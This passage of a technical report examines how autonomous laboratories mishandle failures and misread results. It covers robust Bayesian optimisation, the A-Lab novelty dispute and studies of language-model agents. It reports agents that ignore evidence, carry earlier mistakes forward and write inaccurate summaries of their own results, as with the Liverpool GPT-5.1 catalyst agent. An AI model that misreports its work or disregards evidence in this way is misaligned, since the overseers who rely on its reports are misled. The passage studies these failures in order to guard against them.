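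Ignoring failures did badly because the surrogate receives no new information, so its predictions do not change and the optimiser selects the same impossible experiment again. Óptima's final rule, which drops a mixture after two failed retries without giving the optimiser a value, could have this problem if the mixture itself caused the failures. The problem does not arise when the planner chooses from a finite list and cannot repeat an entry. In a simulated search through 270 possible drug molecules, a planner that ignored failures found the best molecule after testing 7.6% of the list on average, compared with 11.9% for one that used floor padding.

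The strategy in the third row of the table models feasibility separately. One surrogate, trained only on successful experiments, predicts the result, and a second model, trained on both successes and failures, estimates the probability that an experiment will work. Failures therefore don't distort the predicted contact angle. The planner can exclude candidates below a chosen probability, or multiply each candidate's score by that probability. However, the second model needs data on failures before it can predict them, and a high threshold can rule out good candidates. In the drug search, raising the threshold from 20% to 80% reduced the share of failed experiments from 29% to 20%, but nearly doubled the share of the list that the planner had to test, from 8.3% to 16.2%.

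Caution is especially harmful because the best result often lies at the edge of what is possible. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* found this in all the real-world benchmark problems it analysed. The best RAISE mixture, at 50% ethanol, was also at the limit of what the robot could make. The guarantee in *Failure-Aware Gaussian Process Optimization with Regret Bounds* would not cover such a case if the limit were unknown, because it assumes that an optimal solution lies strictly inside the feasible region.

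A feasibility model would have handled the 60% mixture well but the shifted lamp badly. Hickman and colleagues treat feasibility as a fixed property of the recipe, whereas a shifted lamp can make a workable recipe fail temporarily. Two failures at 30 to 36% ethanol would have led the model to avoid the most promising region, just as the false readings did. Iwazaki, Tanabe and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Stochastic Observation Failures*, study failures that occur by chance and give the first algorithm for this problem whose average shortfall per experiment provably tends to zero. They report that earlier heuristics lacked such guarantees and sometimes performed worse in practice. Their second algorithm performs better in practice but has a weaker guarantee. Random failure is still an imperfect model of a shifted lamp, because the lamp stays shifted until somebody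 moves it.

The program should therefore record why each experiment failed alongside the results. RAISE returned different messages for a mixture it could not make and a droplet it could not measure, but the program recorded both as 180°. With the reasons recorded, the planner could permanently exclude impossible mixtures and keep unmeasured ones as candidates.

Repeating an experiment can help to establish the cause of a failure when no message identifies it. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend repeats for estimating noise, checking reproducibility and confirming an apparent optimum. A repeat takes a minute on RAISE, but much longer where each sample has to go through a furnace. Repeating the failed mixture can reveal a momentary fault, but it cannot distinguish a bad mixture from a lasting instrument fault, because the measurement fails every time in both cases. Repeating a mixture that worked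 earlier is more informative, because a failure then points to the instrument.

### Surrogates that resist outliers

Better records of failure help only if the software can detect that a measurement failed. A contaminated sample or a faulty sensor can produce a normal-looking number rather than an error. Robust Bayesian optimisation is designed to limit the influence of such readings by changing how the surrogate model learns from them.

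Ezzerg and colleagues compare each reading with a reference value, either fixed or based on the surrogate's earlier predictions. Readings within a chosen distance L of the reference count exactly as in an ordinary Gaussian process. Beyond L, the surrogate treats a reading as noisier the further it is from the reference. In effect, it multiplies the noise variance by 1 + ((r − L)/c)², where r is the distance from the reference and c controls how quickly the variance grows.

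Suppose again that the surrogate has one observation and predicts the value for the same mixture. Let its prior mean and reference value be 70°, its prior standard deviation 10° and its noise standard deviation 1°, with L = 10° and c = 2°. A false reading of 180° shifts the ordinary prediction by 109°, but the robust one by only about 4°. A false reading of 78° would keep its full influence, because it lies within L of the reference value. The method therefore protects only against large errors. A shifted lamp might also cause small errors, if the software still found an outline but placed it slightly wrong.

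The guarantee concerns regret, the total shortfall from the best possible result over T experiments. Earlier guarantees assumed a limit on the combined size of all errors, which a single huge error can exceed. Ezzerg and colleagues limit only the number of false readings, which can be of any size. They prove that the average regret per experiment still tends to zero if the number of false readings grows no faster than about T^(1/4) with a fixed reference, or T^(1/7) with an adaptive one. When T is 10,000, T^(1/4) is only 10, although this is not an exact limit because the theorem leaves out constants. With no false readings, the guarantee is the same as for the ordinary method.

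Their tests used about T^(1/3) false readings in T experiments, or roughly five in 100, which is more than the theory allows. The RAISE campaigns had three in 26, which fits this formula (the cube root of 26 is about 3). In one test that closely resembles RAISE, the optimiser tuned the training of an image classifier, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1, and the researchers recorded simulated crashes as −2. The ordinary optimiser became too cautious and avoided good settings, while the robust methods largely ignored the crashes. In another test, with a standard one-variable function, an adversary that knew the optimum placed false values early in the search, and the ordinary method again did worst.

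A third test compared the methods on a simulated lunar lander with 36 adjustable parameters. The new methods beat the ordinary optimiser, but none had settled after 300 steps. Two older robust methods did worse than the ordinary optimiser. Ezzerg and colleagues suggest that one of them, which deletes suspected outliers, was also deleting many good readings. All these tests ran on computers, so they do not show how the methods cope with a fault that lasts for part of a laboratory campaign.

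Suwandi and colleagues keep the ordinary formulas for the prediction and its variance, but assume a distribution that gives more probability to extreme values. As a result, the planner explores more widely and is less likely to stay in a misleading region. At q = 2 the method is the ordinary Gaussian process, and lowering q makes extreme values more probable. They tested the method on tuning a beamformer, which combines signals from several sensors to pick out one direction. With corrupted data, the ordinary optimiser reached a signal quality of 7.0 decibels, the best earlier robust method 7.3, and the new method 8.0 at q = 1.5. With clean data, all three finished within 0.2 decibels of each other.

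Lowering q to 0.5 made the corresponding optimiser explore too much, and its result on clean data fell from 7.7 to 6.8 decibels. The method has a regret guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that the surrogate's probabilities are valid, so it does not cover corrupted readings. For a given set of model settings, a false 180° would also move the prediction as far as it would without the method. The evidence that the method resists bad data is therefore purely experimental.

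*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) addresses the related problem of a surrogate model whose assumptions do not fit the quantity under study. Tempering gives the data less weight when the model is updated. This can reduce overconfidence, but it is not designed to identify one false reading among many good ones.

### When an outlier might be a discovery

Removing the three values of 180° could not have made the RAISE campaign miss a discovery, because nobody had measured them. The risk arises when a method discounts or removes real readings. In the robust illustration above, suppose a mixture has a true contact angle of 45°, far below anything seen so far. The ordinary prediction would move about 25° towards it, the robust prediction would move only about 16°, and the prediction from a method that deletes outliers would not move at all.

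Missing values can also be informative, because a measurement can fail when the material is unusual. Hickman and colleagues mention products too fragile or too dim to characterise, and properties beyond an instrument's sensitivity or resolution. On RAISE, a liquid that spread almost flat might leave too little outline for the software to fit, and researchers looking for good wetting would want to know about it.

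Statistical tests for outliers work poorly where discoveries are most likely. De Boi and Van Soom (2026) show in *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test?* that the choice of experiments determines in advance which errors can be detected. In one example, they fit a flat plane to readings at the four corners and the centre of a square. If the centre reading is wrong, 80% of the squared error shows up as disagreement with the plane, but if a corner reading is wrong, only 30% does, because the plane can tilt to fit the wrong value. The infeasible RAISE mixture, with 60% ethanol and 1% SDS, was at a corner of the search space. Nearby errors can also hide one another, which is called masking. The two false readings at 30 to 36% ethanol agreed perfectly, so each made the other look more credible.

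More readings near the surprising one can help, but a planner may not choose them. De Boi and Van Soom simulated a narrow bump that the surrogate did not expect, and a test would detect it 48% of the time. One extra measurement, chosen to make the test as sensitive as possible, raised this to 72%, compared with only 51% for a measurement where the surrogate was most uncertain. In their example, the most useful place to measure was the bump itself, where the surrogate was already confident. Their calculation assumes that the researcher knows what kind of departure to look for and has fixed the surrogate's settings in advance.

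A laboratory can therefore temporarily exclude a surprising reading from the surrogate without deleting it, and repeat both that experiment and one under similar conditions. If the readings agree, a momentary fault becomes unlikely, although a shifted lamp could still affect all of them. The laboratory can test for that with a known mixture, a second instrument or the raw data. In the same system's flow-chemistry campaign, Óptima examined the spectrum behind a suspicious yield of zero and found that it was probably genuine.

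## When the software misreads a material it has not seen

The false readings on RAISE made good mixtures look bad. Interpretation software can also report a success that never happened, which leaves no reason to keep looking. The best-documented example comes from A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where robots try to make inorganic compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable.

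### Reading a powder with X-rays

A-Lab's robots mix powdered ingredients, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and pass it to an X-ray diffractometer. Atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced planes, and X-rays reflected from neighbouring planes reinforce one another only at certain angles. This happens when λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d is the spacing between planes and θ is the angle between the beam and the planes. The instrument records a row of peaks, which crystallographers plot against 2θ. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, the block of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal, while their heights depend on which atoms occupy which places in the cell.

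A heated powder is often a mixture of several crystalline substances, or phases, whose peaks overlap. Identifying the phases means finding a set of known patterns that together account for all the peaks. Rietveld refinement then tests the proposed set. A program calculates the pattern the mixture should give, compares it with the measured one at every angle, and adjusts the unit cell dimensions, peak widths and phase proportions to minimize the difference. A good fit shows that the proposed phases could explain the pattern, but other phases might explain it equally well.

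At A-Lab, neural networks proposed the phases. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes training a separate model for each target compound. The training set contained known structures made of the target's elements, plus the target's computed structure. For each structure, the software simulated 200 patterns with typical distortions, such as strain or stray impurity peaks. To identify a sample, it ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and took the most common answer. Its confidence was the share of versions that gave that answer. A second machine-learning program then carried out the Rietveld refinement.

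The simulated distortions prepared the networks for imperfect samples of the listed phases, but not for unlisted phases. All 100 versions had the same list, so they could give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

### How the result steered the search

For each target, A-Lab first tried up to five recipes that other models had derived from published syntheses. If the refinement showed that the target made up more than half of the product, the search for it could end. Otherwise, a planning algorithm called ARROWS³ took over. It had the lab heat the same ingredients to a temperature 300 °C lower, to see which intermediate phases formed first, and then raise the temperature in 100 °C steps. The algorithm used the results to choose ingredients that would avoid unhelpful intermediates.

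The early recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ formed two phosphates that left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom to drive the final reaction. ARROWS³ found a route through a different intermediate, which left 77, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The planner needed correct identifications to do this. A false failure leads to extra experiments, which may reveal the mistake. A false success is harder to correct because it ends the experiments that could have contradicted it. A misidentified intermediate can also affect other targets. A-Lab kept a shared database of the 88 reactions it had observed between pairs of phases, and skipped recipes whose outcome it could infer from them. This reduced the number of recipes to search by up to 80% for some targets, but one wrong entry could have ruled out a recipe that would have worked.

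Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a jammed rack stops the robots and alerts a graduate student. But when the software misidentifies a material, the result looks like any other.

### Forty-one new materials, or none

In November 2023, A-Lab's builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and the title of their paper called the compounds novel materials. They had picked the targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. Each was marked as theoretical, meaning it was not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large collection of experimentally reported structures.

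Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis on social media (Chemistry World, 2024). He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a fuller study, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials.

Their main objection concerns compositional disorder, in which two or more elements randomly share the same kind of site in a crystal. Sodium and potassium chloride, for example, can form a crystal whose metal sites are in a regular pattern but hold either sodium or potassium at random. Standard calculations need a definite atom at every site, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. A material that chemists have known for decades in its disordered form can appear there as an unreported ordered structure,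 and a search for new materials will select it as a candidate.

Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 compounds that had reportedly made up more than half of the product, including two that people had made by regrinding and reheating A-Lab's samples. They found no evidence of the predicted order in 24 of the 36, and judged that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds. In 18 cases the fit was very poor, often missing intense peaks. In eight, the structure used in the fit differed from the predicted one, and three compounds were already in the ICSD in the form identified. Many compounds had more than one of these problems, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none.

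The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs and estimated the instrument settings. They refitted only some of the patterns and did not call those fits definitive. They also stressed that other recipes might produce the ordered compounds.

### How a mixed oxide became a new compound

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the disputed compounds, has a structure simple enough that we can trace the error from the start. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the rock salt structure, with metal atoms at the corners and face centres of a cube and oxygen atoms between them. In the predicted compound, nickel takes the corners and magnesium the face centres, which gives three magnesium atoms for each nickel. The ICSD had no entry for this ordered compound, so it qualified as a target.

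If the metals are ordered, an X-ray peak should appear at 2θ = 21.1°. When the metals mix at random, every metal site scatters X-rays equally on average, and the waves from alternate layers cancel at this angle. In the ordered crystal the layers differ, so the waves cancel only partly. The resulting peak should be easy to see because its amplitude is proportional to the large difference in scattering between a nickel atom, with 28 electrons, and a magnesium atom, with 12.

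The measured pattern had no such peak. When a fit was poor, A-Lab's builders would replace the ordered structure with a disordered version and fit the pattern again. The structure they published for Mg₃NiO₄ is disordered and fits fairly well. They still counted the target as made, because the composition and the basic crystal structure matched the prediction.

The size of the unit cell supports a more ordinary explanation, that the sample was a solid solution, in which two compounds mix within one crystal. The cell length of a solid solution usually changes in proportion to its composition. The cell is 4.214 ångströms long in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in A-Lab's structure file. If the length is proportional, about 74% of the metal atoms are magnesium, close to the 75% in the recipe. An ordered compound could have a similar cell length, but the missing peak is evidence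 against that. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the sample was a solid solution of the two oxides, which chemists have long studied as a catalyst.

People made the final sample of Mg₃NiO₄ by reheating, so it was not a success of A-Lab's own loop. The loop did produce the sample reported as Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, where the error is harder to detect. The prediction puts tin and antimony on separate sites, but these elements differ by only one electron, so the calculated patterns of the ordered and disordered forms are almost identical. Leeman and colleagues fitted the measured pattern with tin oxide and a disordered compound known since the 1980s, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow. Where both forms fit equally well, the pattern gives no reason to prefer either, and the software reported the ordered one because that was its target.

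### What the correction upheld

A-Lab's builders replied in a correction that Nature published in 2026. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, explains that they used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to inorganic materials instead of novel ones. The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets, and explains that the recipe-planning software did not have access to those reports.

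The team also refitted the diffraction patterns by hand. For each reported success, they looked for known phases that could account for the target's peaks and compared the fits. Where they suspected a solid solution, they estimated its composition from the cell dimensions. After removing Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake, they upheld 36 of the remaining 40 successes. They classed the other four as inconclusive because X-ray diffraction alone could not separate the target from other known phases. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. These 36 compounds are not the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. Independent reviewers assessed the new analysis after publication.

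Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as making the target. The corrected paper counts either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version, since the calculations cannot represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues see this as changing the prediction to suit the result. The two sides can therefore agree on what is in a sample and still disagree on whether A-Lab succeeded. Where the correction reports that a pattern fits only if the target is included, the "target" may be the disordered phase that the critics call a known material.

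The two sides also disagree about the data, particularly where the critics found the fits too poor to identify anything. A-Lab's team had the original measurements, which gives its analysis an advantage, but it was checking its own results. Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, conceded in December 2023 that people could refine the patterns better. His aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve without people.

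Even by the builders' own count, one in ten of the software's reported successes could not be confirmed from its data. That figure does not include targets wrongly recorded as failures or misidentified intermediates, which could also have caused planning errors.

Disorder does not invalidate every prediction. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a study in which chemists tried to make 16 predicted compounds by melting and annealing. Fifteen formed in the predicted ordered structure, at compositions nobody had reported before.

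### The same mistake with MatterGen

MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures, led to a similar error outside Berkeley. In January 2025, its developers announced that they had predicted a new compound, TaCr₂O₆, and made it in a disordered form. Juelsholt (2026) found in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the material had the same structure as TaCrO₄, a disordered tantalum chromium oxide known since 1971.

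The developers had checked for novelty against reference data that included the known compound. Juelsholt attributes the missed match partly to disorder and partly to the fact that crystallographers can describe a unit cell in more than one way. The published atomic positions look different, but they agree within measurement error after one structure is rotated by 90°.

The two compounds have different proportions of tantalum, so Juelsholt also refitted the developers' diffraction pattern. Tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms in the new fit, compared with 33% in the predicted compound and 50% in the known one. The original fit had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is impossible. Vibration weakens the peaks, so leaving it out of a fit can make the amount of tantalum, the heavier element, come out too low. Juelsholt had to correct for an instrument whose details were unavailable,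 so the 43% may not be exact.

Chemists disagree on whether a new composition within a known solid solution is a new material. Juelsholt would count one as new if it had unusually useful properties, but this sample resisted compression less than the known compound did (169 gigapascals against 181). A single compound is little evidence of how often MatterGen repeats known materials, but it does show that a known material can pass a novelty check even when it is in the reference data.

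### Testing other explanations

A laboratory can catch some of these errors before it makes anything. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) treats a predicted ordered structure as a possible "child" of a known disordered "parent". It uses the symmetry of the two structures to look for such relationships, since listing every possible ordering of every known disordered compound would take too much computing. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) recommends a similar check early in the search, so that chemists can reinterpret a doubtful prediction before acting on it.

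Leeman and colleagues argue that the analysis after an experiment should try to explain the pattern with known materials, including unreacted ingredients, before accepting a new one. A-Lab's fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two known compounds and two of the starting oxides, which made up about a third of the sample. If they are right, the reaction was incomplete, and the planner should have considered a longer or hotter treatment instead of recording a success.

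*Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of comparison. Several of its developers had worked on A-Lab, which now uses it. Dara starts with reference structures that contain the sample's elements and builds up combinations one phase at a time, testing each by Rietveld refinement. It stops when another phase improves the fit by less than a set amount, or when it reaches five phases. It groups phases with nearly identical patterns and reports every combination that fits comparably well. If a user adds a predicted structure to the reference structures and a known phase fits equally well, Dara reports both and suggests further measurements.

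For one sample containing six elements, Dara found four explanations with similar remaining errors, from 2.20% to 2.33%. All four had the same two main phases. The third phase could be silicon dioxide or any of three kinds of cobalt compound, because each has a peak near 36.5° and their other peaks were hard to separate from those of the main phases. A program that returned only the best fit would not have passed this uncertainty on to the planner.

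Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 mixtures of known powders. With eight-minute scans, Dara identified all 20 correctly, while Jade, a widely used commercial program, identified 18. They then took 20 reaction products from A-Lab and counted the patterns in which each method accounted for every peak. A human expert did so for 16 patterns, Dara for 15 and Jade for 7. This second test is weaker evidence, because the expert had seen Dara's suggestions and a set of phases can account for every peak and still be wrong.

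Dara also depends on its reference structures. It could not identify a family of disordered lithium manganese titanium oxides because the ICSD has no entry for them. In such cases it usually returns nothing or a poor fit, which warns the user, but there would be no such warning if the unknown material resembled a known one.

### Other measurements and expert review

When several explanations fit the data, the next measurement has to be one that can distinguish between them. The calculated X-ray diffraction pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄, another A-Lab target, is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate that contains no calcium. Measuring the elements in individual grains under an electron microscope could show whether calcium had entered the crystal. Measuring the average composition of the whole powder might not, because the average would include calcium from unreacted compounds. A composition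 measurement could not distinguish the ordered and disordered forms of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, because both contain the same elements in the same proportions. Neutron diffraction can sometimes distinguish elements that scatter X-rays similarly, and chemists have used it to detect partial ordering of nickel and zinc in a related phosphate.

Recent work at A-Lab combines Dara with expert review. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,035 reactions, one for every possible pair of 46 ingredients. Dara analysed the 1,351 diffraction scans, and researchers accepted or rejected its results, refitting a pattern by hand when they judged the software wrong. Two experts then independently scored the quality of each fit from 1 to 3, and a third settled disagreements. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), which draws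 on the same set of reactions, also relied on manual validation.

Review was easier to arrange there because the researchers had fixed the list of reactions in advance, so no later experiment had to wait for an expert. In a closed loop, the expert has to check a result before the planner acts on it. The original A-Lab campaign ran about 21 recipes a day but reported fewer than three successful targets a day. An expert could have reviewed each reported success before the laboratory stopped the search, and marked doubtful ones as inconclusive so that the planner counted them as neither successes nor failures.

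## How language-model agents introduce and carry errors

A language-model agent often does the work of both the planner and the interpretation software. It interprets the results, chooses the next experiment and writes the commands for it. The model works from a running text called its context, which holds its instructions, the data and its earlier conclusions. A mistake in one of these jobs can affect the others without passing through a person or a separate program.

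### Valid commands and safe actions

Laboratory software normally checks that a command is well formed: the instrument exists, the volume is a number, and the temperature is within range. But whether the command is safe also depends on the state of the laboratory. "Heat the reactor to 80 °C" may be safe when the vent is open and dangerous when it is blocked. *Safe-SDL* calls this disconnect the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" and considers it the central problem for autonomous laboratories. A language model can also rely on outdated safety knowledge, or someone can manipulate it into proposing a hazardous procedure.

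A model that knew more about safety would make fewer of these mistakes. LabSafety Bench tests this knowledge with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios in which the model must identify hazards and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. *Safe-SDL* reports that current models still show significant failures on the benchmark, and argues that a laboratory therefore needs safety mechanisms outside the model.

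Even a perfect score on a multiple-choice safety test would be weak evidence that an agent can operate safely in a live laboratory. A test question names the chemicals, describes the equipment and makes clear that it is about safety. In a running laboratory, the agent has to notice the danger unprompted while doing another task, from readings that may be missing or wrong, and soon enough to act. Separate questions also can't test whether an agent will still respect a limit it read two hundred steps earlier. In practice, multiple-choice safety scores poorly predict how well a model assesses risk in a laboratory scene.

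### Mistakes that stay in the context

Because language models learn to predict the next word, a text that already contains mistakes may lead them to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this on a task that needs no planning or specialist knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

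Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To test whether length alone caused this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When the whole history was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that same turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it occurred in larger models too.

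Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, so a laboratory that uses a reasoning model is probably much less vulnerable to self-conditioning. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

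Unlike the adding task, a laboratory campaign requires an agent to use its earlier conclusions, because later experiments build on them. In the task, the dictionary and the words stayed in the context, so a model could work out each answer afresh, and the reasoning models' notes did not refer back to their earlier answers. The scoring also treated a correct addition to a wrong total as correct. In a campaign, the total would still be wrong, and one false premise can lead an agent to wrong conclusions even if it reasons correctly at every later step.

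### When the results make no difference

Agents can also give new results too little weight. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether an agent uses experimental results at all. The agent had to search more than 18,000 human genes for those with a strong effect on a cell, such as changing how much of an immune signalling protein it makes. It chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and the software looked up each result in existing data rather than running laboratory experiments.

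One version of the agent received the true results, and another received shuffled results, in which each gene was paired with another gene's result. Shuffling preserves the overall spread of results but removes any information about which genes matter. The table shows the average number of effective genes found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and the number expected from choosing 640 of 18,000 genes at random.

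| Data set | True results | Shuffled results | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 33 |

Across the five data sets, the agent found 265 genes when given true results and 270 when given shuffled ones. Where it did much better than chance, the advantage must have come mostly from the model's prior knowledge of genes. Two smaller open models also did about as well with shuffled results. Gupta and colleagues' figures comparing the agents with conventional statistical methods are mixed, although they say the conventional methods consistently did better. On one data set, a Gaussian process found 148 genes against 39 for the agent using Llama-3.1-8B, but it found fewer than that agent on three of the other four.

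An agent like this would not change its choices in response to readings. The three false values of 180° that misdirected the RAISE campaign would therefore have done it no harm, but accurate readings could not correct it either. It would do well on chemistry that resembles the published literature, but on unfamiliar chemistry it would keep proposing what the literature favours. It would also make the same choices if a reagent went stale halfway through a campaign.

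The finding comes from older models working without external tools, and it does not apply to every agent. The newer dye-mixing agent described earlier matched its target colours from unlabelled inputs, which it could hardly have done without learning from the results. A laboratory can test whether its own agent learns from results without running new experiments. It can give one copy of the agent the true record of a finished campaign and another copy a shuffled version, then compare what they propose next.

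Agents can neglect some results without ignoring all of them. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that most of the behavioural findings come from 619 runs whose individual steps the researchers labelled, and that some of the agents' tools operated real equipment.

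In 68% of the labelled runs, the agent failed to use at least one result it had obtained. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in only 26% did it revise a belief because evidence contradicted it. Not revising a belief isn't always an error, because an agent that was right from the start had nothing to revise. Unused results were most common in tasks with a well-defined procedure (82% of runs), where overlooking one may do little harm, but they also occurred in 60% of runs on tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown substance.

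Better instructions may not help much. In a statistical model of task success, the reasoning ability of the underlying language model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the software around it for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. One or two steps improved performance on some routine tasks, but on the harder identification tasks, agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

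The same weakness can appear outside science. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that during cybersecurity tests, its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were not as described.

### A catalyst search in Liverpool

The most detailed record of an agent's mistakes in a working laboratory comes from the University of Liverpool. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to search for mixtures that produce hydrogen under light. The agent could combine up to ten of 25 ingredients, including light-absorbing particles, a platinum salt and the detergent SDS. It designed 16 mixtures at a time, and a mobile robot carried the vials between the instruments.

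The agent made its first serious error before the first experiment. It found a suitable amount of platinum in the literature but then treated the dissolved platinum salt as pure platinum. Only about 40% of the salt's mass is platinum, so the mixtures contained far less than intended. The software could not have stopped this error because the recipes complied with all its rules, which limited the total volume and the number of ingredients and prohibited adding acid and base together. After batch 24, the agent correctly concluded from its results that more platinum helped.

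The agent also misread its own data. Batch 13 was an exact copy of batch 12. After batch 15, the agent reported that small changes in the amount of SDS made little difference, although halving the amount had cut hydrogen production by almost half. The agent didn't notice this mistake until batch 19.

After batch 20, the team shortened the exposure to light from 60 minutes to 15 because the chemists realised that the best mixtures were producing more hydrogen than the detector could measure. The detector's signal had begun to split into two peaks, but the agent received only the area of each peak and could not detect the split. The team explained the shorter exposure to the agent and added that the ranking of the mixtures should stay much the same. The leading mixtures were then measured again in three batches. The agent and a team of chemists then each designed ten more batches, or 160 experiments,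 starting from the same data.

The agent soon found that 1.25 ml of platinum solution worked better at the new exposure time than the 0.5 ml in its best 60-minute recipe. But its summary after batch 29 again listed the 0.5 ml recipe as the best, and this affected every remaining batch. The team repeated the last four batches with new instructions. This time the agent correctly described the difference between the two exposure times, but still designed a batch with the old amount of platinum. Its next summary gave the right amount, but two batches later the error returned, and all 16 mixtures in the final batch used 0.5 ml. The agent could have passed a written test on the change in exposure time, so such a test might not have revealed its failure to act on that change.

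Yeow and colleagues attribute the relapses to the agent's limited context and to failures of its data-analysis tool. The correct results were in the campaign's database throughout, so a few lines of ordinary code could have selected the best mixture since batch 21 and given it to the agent before each decision. The statement that the ranking should stay much the same may also have made the old recipe look reasonable. In a further run, people watched for failed analyses and had to restart four of the ten batches.

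### A narrow search

In their 160 experiments, the chemists tested 88 different mixtures. The agent tested 75 in one run and 64 in another, although it was instructed to look for substantial improvements instead of tuning its best mixture so far. Some of the difference may come from a separate instruction to allow for noise, which led the agent to repeat experiments, but the chemists also ran most of their early mixtures three times.

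The team restarted the agent 20 times from the data available after batch 23 and asked each copy for the next batch. Of the 320 mixtures proposed, 194 contained the same four active ingredients: one type of particle, ascorbic acid, the platinum salt and SDS. When the team ran the same test at the start of the campaign, only two of 320 mixtures had this combination. GPT-5.1 therefore learned from results, unlike the agents that Gupta and colleagues tested, but it stayed too close to what had already worked.

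The chemists tried mixtures of particles and other particle types, and their best recipe used a different particle with more platinum. In 15 repeats of each winning recipe, theirs produced an average of 126 micromoles of hydrogen per hour, compared with 117 and 103 for the agent's two recipes. Given the scatter in the readings, the gap between 126 and 117 could be due to chance, but the gap between 126 and 103 is very unlikely to be. The chemists' results also varied less, with a standard deviation of 8, compared with 17 and 15 for the agent's.

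This compares the agent with one team of experts, who had information it lacked. For example, they could see that SDS changed the appearance of the liquid, which later prompted them to test similar detergents. One of these raised hydrogen production from 93 to 108 micromoles per hour in the best recipe from the first 20 batches. The chemists also spent longer reasoning, which Möller and colleagues put at 34.7 person-hours, against about one hour for the agent.

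The batch size may also have hurt the agent's performance. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, an earlier paper from the same group, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that language models planned best when they chose one experiment at a time, an approach they considered workable for some tasks. An agent that has to choose 16 mixtures at once commits to all of them before it sees any result.

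### Why self-checking misses some errors

Agents that check their own work can still introduce and carry errors. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models without reasoning to verify their answers did not fully remove self-conditioning. The Liverpool agent reviewed its data after every batch, and some of its worst errors first appeared in those reviews. A faulty review can do more damage than no review, because the agent treats the review's summary as a reliable account of the data.

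Whether rechecking helps depends largely on where the error came from. The model returned to 0.5 ml of platinum solution because its context was full of results from the longer exposure. A fresh copy of the model that received only the 15-minute results would probably not have made that mistake. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that removing the earlier conversation reduced self-conditioning. However, it is difficult to remove old conclusions without also losing data the campaign has collected.

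Restarting the agent did not reliably correct its mistake in the platinum salt calculation. Yeow and colleagues examined 20 new starts with the same reference files. The agent attempted the calculation in seven of them and repeated the mistake in most of those seven. The error came from the model itself, so a second copy asked to check the calculation would probably have approved it.

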